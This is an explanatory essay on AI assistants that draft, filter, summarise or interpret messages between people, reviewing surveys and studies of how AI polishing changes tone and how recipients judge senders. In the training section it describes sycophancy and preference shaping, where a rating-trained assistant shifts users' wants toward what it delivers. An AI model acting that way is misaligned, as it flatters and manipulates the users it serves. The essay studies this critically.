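# AI assistants that mediate human relationships, and the problem of preference shaping

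## How an AI assistant comes between two people

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages for one of them. The AI may do a little, as when a phone keyboard completes a text to a friend, or a lot, as when a chatbot writes a whole apology to a sister. The definition comes from *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 paper by Hancock, Naaman and Levy, researchers at Stanford and Cornell. The paper predates ChatGPT, and one of its main examples is Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers three short answers to an incoming email. General-purpose chatbots can now do this and much more.

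This definition requires the AI system to act on behalf of one of the people communicating. It excludes talking to Siri, or to a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, because those systems represent nobody. An assistant is the AI system between two people, and the user is the person it works for, who may be either the sender or the recipient of a message. The other person has not chosen the assistant and often does not know that the user has one.

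Hancock and colleagues compare this arrangement to the relationship in economics between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Agents sometimes have aims of their own. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock wondered whether an assistant that belongs to Google might have an interest that conflicts with the user's. The textbook comparison also assumes that the principal's wants stay fixed while the agent works.

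### Magnitude and autonomy

AI-mediated communication varies in its medium, in the system's goal (making the user sound trustworthy, for instance) and in whether the system helps the sender or the receiver. Two other dimensions from the 2020 paper matter more here. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, from correcting a spelling to writing the entire text. Autonomy is how far the AI can act on messages without the sender's supervision. A sender who picks one of three suggested replies keeps most of the control, while one who lets an assistant chat with matches on a dating site gives most of it up.

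Magnitude and autonomy vary separately. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (Aoyama, Chujo and colleagues, 2025) plots them on a grid. The grammar checker Grammarly is low on both. Smart Reply is high in magnitude and low in autonomy, since the software writes the whole reply but the user chooses whether to send it. In one experiment, researchers altered people's facial expressions during video calls without notifying them. This is low in magnitude and high in autonomy, since the changes were small and entirely unsupervised.

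Aoyama and colleagues built a prototype in which Alice chats with an agent that stands in for Bob, while Bob chats separately with an agent that stands in for Alice. The agents pass information to each other, but Alice and Bob never read each other's messages directly. If Alice mentions that she went to the cinema, the agent on Bob's side may bring it up later, in different words, when it fits the conversation. One use they propose is calming a political argument, with agents that leave out the outbursts and convey only each side's main points.

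### Four jobs, and who sees what

An assistant can do four jobs between two people. It can draft or rewrite messages, filter incoming ones, summarise them, or interpret them and give advice. The following example of an invented family shows how these jobs differ.

Ana and Ben are sister and brother. Their mother is eighty-one, lives alone, and fell in her kitchen in March. Ana lives ten minutes away and handles the shopping and doctor's appointments. Ben lives four hours away. Ana wants him to come every second weekend, but Ben thinks their mother should move into a care home. They argue about it by text, and only Ana has an AI assistant on her phone.

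The first way an assistant comes between two people is by drafting their messages. Suppose Ben writes to his sister Ana that he can't drop everything each time their mother has a bad week, and that maybe they should look at homes. Ana drafts a reply saying that he hasn't visited since March and has no business talking about dropping everything, then asks the assistant to make it less harsh. In the assistant's version, she tells him that she knows the distance is hard on him, that she is getting tired, and that she would like to talk about sharing the visits. She sends it. Ben sees only this version, under her name, without the reproach about March and with little sign that she is angry.

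A week later Ben sends nine texts in one evening. Ana has set the assistant to hold back hostile messages until morning, and it holds back three. In one of the three, Ben is rude in the first line and admits in the second that he dreads the phone call about another fall. He sees that all nine messages were delivered and assumes that Ana has read them. She sees only six, and has no reason to look for the rest unless the app lists what it has held back.

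Filtering is hard to place under the 2020 definition. Hancock and colleagues exclude email filters, news feeds and friend suggestions because a concept that included every algorithm supporting human communication would be too broad to guide research. That seems right for a spam folder, but less so for an assistant that reads a brother's texts during a quarrel and chooses which ones his sister sees tonight. Such a filter acts for a particular person, on messages meant for her, and can change the quarrel as much as rewriting the messages can.

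By the end of the month the thread is forty messages long, and Ana, who is at work, asks the assistant for a summary. It reports that Ben wants a care home and cannot visit more often. Ben had written "maybe" about the home and offered to come for two weeks in August. Ana could scroll up and find this, but Ben has no way of knowing that she is replying to the summary.

The assistant's last job is to interpret messages and give advice, without writing or editing the messages themselves. Ana pastes in Ben's latest text and asks what he means and what she should do. The assistant answers that he may feel guilty and be avoiding the subject, and suggests that she set a limit on what she will do alone. Ana then writes to Ben in her own words. Ben sees her message but not the interpretation of his character behind it, which the assistant produced from one side of the story.

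*From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) treats AI-guided communication, in which the AI supplies the strategy and the person writes the message, as separate from AI-mediated communication. Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI this way. Most said that their friends and family just take their side, and that they turned to AI as a neutral third party. The interviews can show that people expect AI to be neutral, but not whether it is. The distinction between guiding and mediating is also less clear than the new term suggests. Hancock and colleagues had already listed, among tools for receivers, software that assesses whether a sender may be lying, which interprets messages without changing them.

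In all four jobs, Ben knows less about the exchange than Ana does. When the assistant filters or summarizes, Ana may also know less than she would have without its help.

### How many people do this

In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a February survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them daily. Pew's list of uses doesn't include writing to other people, and the closest use listed is emotional support or advice, at 10%. When asked how chatbots affect their relationships, 6% of adults said they help, 7% said they hurt, and 35% said neither. Nearly all the rest don't use chatbots.

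The same month, the polling company YouGov asked 2,442 adults about the AI features built into messaging apps. Over the previous month, 13% had used them to rewrite or edit a message, 13% to draft one from scratch, 8% to generate suggested replies and 7% to summarise a chat. Two-thirds had used none. These figures don't include people who copy a text into a separate chatbot, as Ana does when she asks for advice.

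YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens, asked about AI tools of any kind. One in five had used AI to write an email to someone, and one in four had used it for advice on a personal matter. About half ruled out each of these uses for themselves. Among people who write with AI, 14% (roughly 6% of all adults) had sent whole documents or messages without editing them. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that the share who never write with AI fell from 60% to 51% in about a year, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. In June, 28% told YouGov that they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight, though they might not do so in practice.

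People also use AI to practise conversations before having them with each other. In a survey for Elon University, *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 24% of language-model users role-play personal encounters in advance. In the same survey, 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, yet more users said AI had improved their social skills (18%) than worsened them (9%). *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that the most common use of AI in dating is to draft messages to possible partners and interpret their replies, but the story is based on interviews and gives no count.

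None of these poll questions separates personal messages from work messages, and none covers filtering. The polls also disagree about how many people use AI. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, more than the share who told Pew that they ever use a chatbot. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap. A fair guess is that between a tenth and a quarter of American adults have had AI help with a personal message or a personal problem. Surely fewer rely on it every week.

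### What the ratings measure

Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that produces text by computing, over and over, which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers first fit the model to a vast body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In a further stage, people look at two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these marks. It gives each reply a score *r*, and in the usual version the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

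1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a reply with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers adjust the language model over many rounds so that its replies score higher. The reward model serves as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number to be maximized in training. Many developers add other signals, such as users' thumbs-up ratings or the judgements of another AI system that works from written principles.

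Suppose a rater sees Ana's angry draft and two softened versions of it, and the version the rater picks gets a higher score. The score doesn't reflect how Ben reacts or how the family is doing in October. If raters tend to like replies that take the user's side, those replies earn higher scores. This is one way an AI system can develop sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. A rating records what the rater approved of at the time, which isn't enough to show that the assistant served the user well.

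### What Ana wants and what is good for her

That argument requires distinguishing preferences from interests, beliefs and habits. A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher, as shown in choices, ratings or statements. For example, Ana would rather have Ben's time at weekends than his money for a paid carer. Her interests are what is good for her, and they can conflict with her preferences. She may prefer to do everything herself, even if this harms her sleep, her health and her friendship with her brother. A belief is something she takes to be true. She thinks Ben stays away because he doesn't care, but he has used up his leave, and one honest phone call could correct her belief. She can also form a habit without deciding to. By the summer, Ana runs every text to Ben through the assistant before sending it, though if someone asked, she might say that she would rather not.

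A new belief about Ben's leave may change what Ana wants from him, and her habit of consulting the assistant determines how often it can supply new beliefs. Preference shaping is any change the assistant causes in what a person wants, whether or not anyone intended it. Many such changes are welcome. If the assistant correctly tells Ana that their mother qualifies for a free weekend carer, Ana may stop wanting Ben to cover weekends, and most people would call that learning. But she may also stop wanting this because the assistant has told her for months that each of his texts is an evasion.

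Suppose that in March Ana would give 8 out of 10 to an arrangement in which Ben comes every second weekend, and 3 to one in which she manages alone and the two of them hardly speak. By October, after six months of the assistant's advice, she would give the first a 4 and the second a 7. She and Ben now hardly speak. When asked how things have turned out with the assistant's help, she sincerely answers 7, though in March she would have given the same outcome a 3.

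That 7 fits two different histories. In one, Ana learned over the summer that Ben cancels, that his visits upset their mother, and that she copes better without waiting for him. In the other, a slanted account of Ben led her to give up a wish she would have kept if she had heard a fairer one. Her satisfaction is the same in both, so it cannot by itself show that the assistant served her. Going back to the March ranking doesn't solve this, because Ana may have been wrong in March about what she needed and learned better since. To tell the histories apart, someone would have to know what the assistant told her, whether it was true, how people in her position fared without an assistant, and whether she would accept the way her mind changed if she could see the whole process. Training makes the problem worse. A system trained to get high ratings can raise its score by shifting users' wants toward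 what it already delivers, as well as by serving them better. Researchers have used formal models of changing preferences to work out the conditions under which training favours the shift.

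## How drafting and rewriting change the message

The assistant's effect on a single message is easier to measure than a shift in what Ana wants, which would build up over months, because researchers can compare the text before and after. They have found that rewriting tends to make messages more formal, less personal and less hostile, and that different people's writing becomes more alike.

### From intention to sent text

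When someone writes a message with an AI assistant, part of what they mean can be lost at each step. Suppose Ana wants Ben to know that she is worn out, that she is angry about March, and that she still wants him to come. She can describe this to the assistant in a prompt, or give it text to work on, such as a finished draft or the first words of a sentence. The assistant then suggests a wording, which she accepts, edits or rejects.

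When people prompt an AI to write a message, some of what they mean can be lost before the model writes anything. In *PersonaMail* (2026), participants wrote 24 emails with AI help on matters such as asking for a raise or ending a collaboration, and they struggled to describe the tone they wanted. They also found it hard to correct the tone of one passage without making the rest of the email inconsistent. One participant always replaced the stock "finds you well" opening with a personal greeting.

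Suggestions that appear while the sender is typing are shorter and easier to ignore, but they can still supply much of the text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write four short texts each in English. Sixty-five of them saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a few grey words that appeared whenever they paused. They accepted only 12% of these suggestions and dismissed most of the others within half a second by typing on. Even so, suggested text made up 53% of the Indian participants' writing and 42% of the Americans'.

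In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about six out of ten tasks. Most participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) started from an AI draft and revised it to sound like themselves, but their final texts stayed close to the draft. This matters for a message like Ana's because someone revising a draft can see a wrong word, but nothing on the page shows that a sentence about March is missing.

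### Edits that change the meaning

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot however they liked. About half of these used it lightly, for information or advice, and the rest had it generate much of the essay. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. The light users' essays resembled those of people without a chatbot.

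The participants decided for themselves how heavily to use the chatbot, so people without a firm opinion may have let it do more of the work. The essays also cannot show whether the writers' own opinions had changed. A second experiment in the same paper avoids self-selection by starting from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

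The students' edits changed the meaning slightly, in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. Under that instruction, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". The expert's comments may have prompted some changes in substance, but the shift in emotional language was even larger when the models worked without them.

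The same small edits matter more in a family argument than in a student essay, because losing a "perhaps" can turn a suggestion into a demand. They also occur in tools that millions of people have on their phones. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) lists sentences that Apple's software rewrote, including one in which the writer's feeling "selfish and spoiled" became feeling "guilty and indulgent". The edit turns an admission of a fault into an expression of remorse, which would matter to someone waiting for an apology.

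Personal stories are closer to what people tell each other. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 of them, including transcribed interviews and Reddit posts, and tracked 13 features of style. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction, whether the prompt asked them to improve the story or just to rewrite it. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while the vocabulary became more varied and the punctuation more elaborate. In the rewrites, narrators described fewer actions as they happened and looked back more. They used "because" and similar words less often, and abstract nouns such as "situation" more often.

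In one story, the writer describes a break-up over the phone in long, rushed, unpunctuated sentences that end with "I can't stop crying." GPT-5.4 kept nearly all the facts but split the sentences into tidy clauses and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying." The new version sounds like someone who has had time to think. Van Nuenen did not test whether human readers notice such changes.

### Writing that becomes more alike

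If a model pushes everyone's writing in the same direction, writers become harder to tell apart. Van Nuenen tested this by having a program compare each rewritten story with all 300 originals and pick the one closest in style. It picked the right original for 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1% of Gemini's. Random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same convergence between countries. They scored how similar Indians' and Americans' essays on the same topic were, with 1 meaning identical in content and style. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward the Indian style. When the topic was a favourite festival, the first suggestion was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping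 the goddess Laxmi with their families, while those who used AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit almost any holiday.

The task most like an ordinary message was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, which gave the writers little reason to mention food or festivals. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer as Indian or American for 83% of the emails written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Since 36 of the 65 people in the AI group were Indian, answering "Indian" every time would have scored 55%. The suggestions reduced Indian writers' errors no more than Americans', so corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence. Indian participants used the suggestions more, which may explain part of it. The experiment was small, and its texts were mostly short essays for strangers.

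### What a reader can still tell about the sender

Convergence is a loss for the reader if it removes differences that told them something about the sender. But if two people differ only in how they use commas, an editor who removes the difference makes both of them easier to read. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) designed a test to distinguish these two cases.

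They treat polishing as a channel that runs from the sender's state to the reader's inference. The sender is in some state *s*, such as a degree of hostility, and writes a message *m*. The polisher, written Π, turns this into a new message Π(*m*). A reader, written ρ, sees a message and estimates *s* from it. Chen and Chen take *s* to be the rating that human annotators gave the original message. They then define retention, the share of the signal that survives polishing, as

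retention = corr(ρ(Π(*m*)), *s*) / corr(ρ(*m*), *s*).

Here corr is a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the reader orders the messages exactly as the annotators did and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For toxicity, meaning how hostile or abusive a comment is, the correlation was 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 after one model had polished them. Retention was therefore 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%.

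Chen and Chen applied this test to about 34,000 messages and six social signals: toxicity, politeness, emotional intensity, irony, empathy and distress. Four models with freely downloadable weights, three Qwen and one Llama, polished the messages. The prompt was one an ordinary user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For comparison, Chen and Chen had software translate each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it. The main readers were language models they had trained to predict the annotators' ratings.

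| Polisher | Words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Irony kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 90% | 95% | 101% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 101% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 97% |

Across these conditions and nine more with other prompts, each ten percent of words changed lowered toxicity retention by about 9.7 points and politeness retention by 7.8. Retention of irony, empathy, sentiment and topic fell by less than one point. The number of changed words explains only part of the loss. At 9.7 points per ten percent, translation into German and back should have lowered toxicity retention by about 20 points, but it lowered it by only 8. Polishing does more damage because of which words it removes. Llama-3.1-8B deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that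 contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. People use both to show that they are furious, although style guides treat them as excess.

After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the reader's toxicity ratings fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth, but by only 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. In one pair of comments, annotators had scored the originals at 0.17 and 0.89 for toxicity. The reader scored the polished versions at 0.04 and 0.01, so the openly hostile writer now seemed the milder of the two. Polishing made messages seem more distressed at every level of original distress, and the calmest messages rose the most. A recipient might therefore miss real anger and also worry about someone who is fine.

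To test whether readers could learn to adjust for polishing, Chen and Chen retrained their reader model on polished messages. Polishing had lowered the model's correlation for toxicity from 0.830 to 0.345, and retraining raised it to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. Most of the toxicity loss remained because polishing had turned messages of very different hostility into nearly the same text. Telling a language model that an AI had polished the messages, and asking it to judge the original writer, recovered only 6%.

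These numbers probably overstate the problem for someone like Ana. The polishers were small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading commercial assistants of 2026. The most dramatic results all come from Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-14B did little harm under the same prompt. The readers were machines, and most of the messages were tweets, online comments and requests to strangers. Ben has known Ana all his life and knows what they argued about last week, so he may well guess that a gracious paragraph from her in the middle of a quarrel leaves something out. But van Nuenen's results show that much stronger models also flatten a writer's style, some of them heavily. No one has yet measured how well siblings or couples understand each other through polished messages.

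### When the sender wants the anger removed

The obvious defence of removing hostility is that the sender asked for it. Ana told the assistant to make her draft less harsh, and it did. Most people have sent an angry message they later regretted, and an assistant that prevents a few of these helps them. Chen and Chen also point out that polishing gives senders some privacy. Ana doesn't have to show her brother everything she feels.

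Some evidence suggests that softer messages work better. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails about delicate matters, such as refusing a new employee a private office. GPT-4o played the recipients and judged whether each email had achieved its goal. Emails written by people succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% and 54% for the two best models. When models rewrote people's emails, the emails became more formal and empathetic, and the success rate usually rose. But an AI judge may be biased toward AI writing, so the results don't establish how a human employee would react.

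*From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) makes a similar case for public comments. In its experiments, restyling hateful and toxic comments often moved their emotional tone from negative to neutral or positive while preserving what the paper calls semantic content. This approach treats hostility as style that an editor can change without changing the message, whereas Chen and Chen treat it as information about the sender. Both views are reasonable, and which one fits depends on the message. A stranger insulted online rarely learns anything worth knowing from the insult, but Ben learns from Ana's anger that the present arrangement is close to breaking down.

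The defence also depends on what the sender requested. It works well when the sender asked the assistant to remove an insult, but less well for Chen and Chen's prompt, which asked only for polish and told the model to keep the meaning. Ana's request falls between these. She wanted a less harsh message, but she did not ask the assistant to drop the fact that Ben hasn't visited since March. She could have put that sentence back before sending, so some of the responsibility is hers.

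Sometimes a harsh message is the right one. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a customer whose complaint will get through a bureaucracy only if it is very strongly worded. They asked a Qwen model to rewrite emails to be cold and informal, and it failed until they showed it human-written examples. An assistant with this limitation can help Ana soften a message, but not stand firm when a gentle approach has stopped working.

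### Calmed down, or only hidden

A gentle message from Ana could mean that she has calmed down, or that she is as angry as before and the assistant has hidden it. In Chen and Chen's terms, calming down changes *s*, and *m* changes as a result, while polishing changes only *m*. Ben may receive the same words either way, but he would be wise to respond differently. If Ana has calmed down, he can take the offer to talk at face value. If she hasn't, her anger is likely to come out the next time he cancels, and he will have had no warning.

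Psychologists who study emotion regulation draw a similar line between reappraisal, coming to see a situation differently before the emotion has fully formed, and suppression, holding back the expression of an existing emotion. Suppression changes what other people see but does not reduce the feeling. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat app for couples that tries to encourage reappraisal. When one partner types something aggressive, the app holds the message back and suggests a direction for rewording it. It has no button that swaps in a finished replacement, so the user either rewrites the message or sends the original.

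Chan and colleagues had couples discuss real disagreements in arranged 16-minute sessions, and analysed questionnaires from 31 people. A bare warning made no significant difference compared with a chat without intervention. Advice in a neutral tone improved how well people said they had communicated. Advice in a warm, empathetic tone did too, and raised their scores for self-reflection and for understanding their partner's point of view. Chan and colleagues conclude that the neutral advice changed what people said but not how they felt.

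The data don't fully support that conclusion. On the scale for thoughts and feelings, which ran to 7, the median was 5.17 with no intervention, 5.83 with neutral advice and 6.00 with empathetic advice. The difference between the two kinds of advice was not statistically significant. The participants were mostly young couples who wanted to improve their relationships, and they rated themselves. In real quarrels at home, some preferred the neutral version because they had no patience for longer text. The study makes it plausible that people calm down when they have to stop and find new words themselves. It cannot show that a one-click rewrite leaves people angrier, because no participant had one. Ana may feel better just for having typed the furious draft. But if an assistant rewrites the message for her, she no longer has to reconsider it, and Ben can't tell from the text whether she did.

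### Asking the assistant to keep the tone

Senders can ask a model to keep their tone, but how much this helps depends on the model. Chen and Chen tested a request to preserve the writer's exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity. Qwen3-14B kept the whole toxicity signal by changing only 2% of the words. Llama-3.1-8B changed 37% of the words, about as many as without the request, but its retention of the toxicity signal rose from 42% to 64%. Asking for a more professional message instead lowered retention to 60% for Qwen3-14B and 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

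Van Nuenen found that asking the stronger commercial models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average change in style by 32%. The request cut the increase in emotional words and in word length by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. Sometimes it backfired. When one person wrote about messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy, Claude, told to keep the voice, added that the writer felt a deep, almost instinctive need to see other people doing okay. The writer had said more plainly that they loved to keep everyone happy.

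A request to correct only the grammar was the safest prompt that Chen and Chen tried. Both models changed 3% to 6% of the words and kept at least 98% of the toxicity signal. Abdulhai and colleagues found that grammar-only edits could alter an essay's conclusion, but their models were also given an expert's comments on the argument. Chen and Chen's toxicity measure also would not detect a change such as a reversed claim about self-driving cars, so a sender who asks only for grammar corrections should still reread the result. Such a request also wouldn't help Ana, who wants her message to be less harsh. She might do better with a more specific instruction, such as to remove the insult and keep the sentence about March, but neither Chen and Chen nor van Nuenen tested one.

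## What recipients conclude about the sender

When Ben reads a message from Ana, he also judges whether she means it, whether she cares about him, and how much trouble she took. Polishing may have removed some of the tone he would use to judge this. If he learns or suspects that an AI wrote the message, he may judge her differently even though the words are the same.

### Why effort carries information

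*PeerPen* (2026) presents an AI writing assistant of the same name for people who answer posts in online mental health communities. The assistant made replies easier to write, but participants worried about whether assisted replies would still be genuine. Besides offering comfort or advice, a reply shows that somebody read the post, thought about it and chose to spend time answering. When an assistant saves the writer time, the reply becomes weaker evidence of that attention.

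Economists call an action a signal when other people use it to infer something they cannot observe. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) applies signalling theory to written messages. In its account, a signal is more credible when it is hard to fake, is easy to verify and requires a sacrifice from the sender. A handwritten apology is stronger than a text message on all three counts, and chatbots weaken any written apology. But effort is informative only because people who care are more willing to make it. For example, a good apology names what hurt the other person, and someone who is sorry has more reason to work that out.

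Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much an assistant can change this. Suppose Ana sends Ben an apology after a bad week of texts. Before reading it, he thinks it equally likely that she is sincere and that she only wants him to stop complaining. Suppose also that, without AI, a sincere sibling sends a good apology 90% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time. After a good apology, the chance that Ana is sincere is

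(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.75.

With AI, writing a good apology is easy for everyone. If the figures rise to 95% for sincere siblings and 85% for insincere ones, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever AI helps insincere people more than sincere ones. A sincere Ana is now slightly more likely to send a good apology, but Ben has much less reason to believe it. He also learns less from not getting a good apology, which would lower the chance that Ana is sincere to 12.5% without AI but only to 25% with it. If Ben reasons correctly, his trust averages 50% across all siblings with or without AI, but AI makes it harder for him to tell sincere siblings from insincere ones.

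All this assumes Ben knows what Ana's phone can do. If he doesn't, he will keep concluding 75% when the evidence supports only 53%.

### When the recipient doesn't know

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied real conversations in which people could only guess whether their partner was using AI. They ran two randomised experiments with about a thousand online workers, who chatted in pairs through a custom app. In the first, with 219 pairs, the app randomised each person separately to be offered Google's smart replies or not. According to an earlier version by Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021), each pair had to agree on three ways for Mechanical Turk, the platform they worked on, to better handle unfairly rejected work. The chats lasted about seven minutes.

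Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Their partners also liked them more. The more smart replies a person used, the more cooperative and closer their partner felt they were. The partner's messages also became more positive, even when the researchers counted only typed messages. Because the researchers assigned smart replies at random, these differences cannot come from friendlier people choosing to use them.

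After the chat, participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. By contrast, the more use they suspected, the less cooperative, less close and more dominant they rated the partner, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use, so participants probably blamed some partners for smart replies they had never sent. But this second result is only a correlation, and dislike may have caused the suspicion. Someone who found a partner curt or distracted may have concluded that the partner was using canned answers.

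The second experiment, with 291 pairs, makes the benefit to tone look less certain. Pairs whose app offered only negative suggestions had more negative conversations than pairs with positive suggestions or Google's usual ones. But Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions. The messages were also short, stock replies between strangers with a practical task, which are very different from an apology to a brother.

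Zhu and Molnar tested longer and more personal messages. They asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex, who was thanking a close friend, applying to be a nanny, applying for an office job or giving a colleague feedback. ChatGPT had written all four emails. Zhu and Molnar told one group of readers that Alex had written the email alone, and another that AI had written all of it and Alex had changed nothing. They told a third group that either could be true, and gave the fourth no information about AI. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score on which zero is average.

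| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex may have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers without any information judged Alex just as favourably as readers who knew that Alex had written every word. The uncertain group shows how much suspicion a reminder produces. If people in doubt mix the two known cases in proportion to their probabilities, then

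*I*(uncertain) = (1 − *p*) × *I*(human) + *p* × *I*(AI),

where *I* is the average impression and *p* is the chance that AI wrote the email. Solving for *p* gives 19.4%. Readers whom the experiment had reminded about AI judged Alex as if the chance were about one in five, and readers without the reminder as if it were zero.

Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is not quite fair, since someone who used AI for one message in that time wrote the others alone, and the AI condition described an email that the sender had not edited at all. Few adults in YouGov's poll had ever sent an unedited AI message. One in five may therefore be a sensible guess, or even too high. Zero is harder to defend, and will become more so as more people have AI write whole messages.

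Readers had not become warier seven months later. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports a second experiment by Zhu and Molnar, with 654 new participants and new messages, including a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Readers who knew about the AI thought that Alex had put in less time and mental effort, and that the text reflected Alex's feelings less accurately. Mental effort and accuracy together statistically explained the whole penalty. Readers who were told nothing about how the text was written credited Alex with as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer.

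In The Conversation's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, Molnar writes that frequent AI users were no more likely than other people to suspect undisclosed use, though they punished disclosed use slightly less. So Ben would probably take a polished apology at face value even if he had an AI assistant himself.

### When the recipient knows

People judge a sender much more harshly when they know AI helped with a message, even when the sender is a friend. In Liu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), 208 participants imagined receiving a message from a friend who had written it with help from AI, with help from another person, or alone. According to Wan and Hwang's summary, people who use AI this way seem to make less effort, which can lower satisfaction with the relationship.

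Recipients reacted about as badly to help from another person as to help from AI. A 2023 study by Ohio State University's Liu and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*, found no significant difference between the two in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty about the relationship or appropriateness. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that people object more to outsourcing the message than to the use of AI. Liu and colleagues had expected effort to matter because, according to two psychological theories of relationships, people are less satisfied when a partner seems to put in less effort. On this view, Ben wants Ana's effort both as evidence that she cares and for its own sake.

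The kind of task matters too. In six studies with 3,935 British participants, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people were judged most harshly for using AI on tasks that maintain a relationship. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* (Collins) gives love letters, apologies and wedding vows as examples, and says recipes and schedules attracted far less criticism. People who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the writing was good and they were open about the AI. Claessens and colleagues think low effort counts against people partly because others take it as a sign that they care less. This would explain the milder response to recipes, which people don't usually read as a sign of how much the writer cares.

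### Weak evidence or bad evidence

The Bayes example does not predict everything in these results. It implies that an AI-assisted apology should tell Ben less about Ana, but he should think worse of her than he did before it arrived only if he treats the decision to use AI as a bad sign in itself. Whether AI weakens the evidence or counts against the sender, a thank-you note or apology should get a lower rating than the same words written without AI. Experiments can distinguish the two explanations by using unfriendly messages instead. If AI merely weakens the evidence, a sender who blames or brags with its help should seem less cold than one who does so alone.

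Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this prediction. Their participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. After harsh criticism of the event, John sent either an apology or a message blaming the participant. Some copies had a label stating that John had written parts of the message with the help of AI. In the first study, 119 people rated on a nine-point scale how likely a warm person would be to write like this, and how likely a cold person would be. Khadpe and colleagues then calculated

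score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating).

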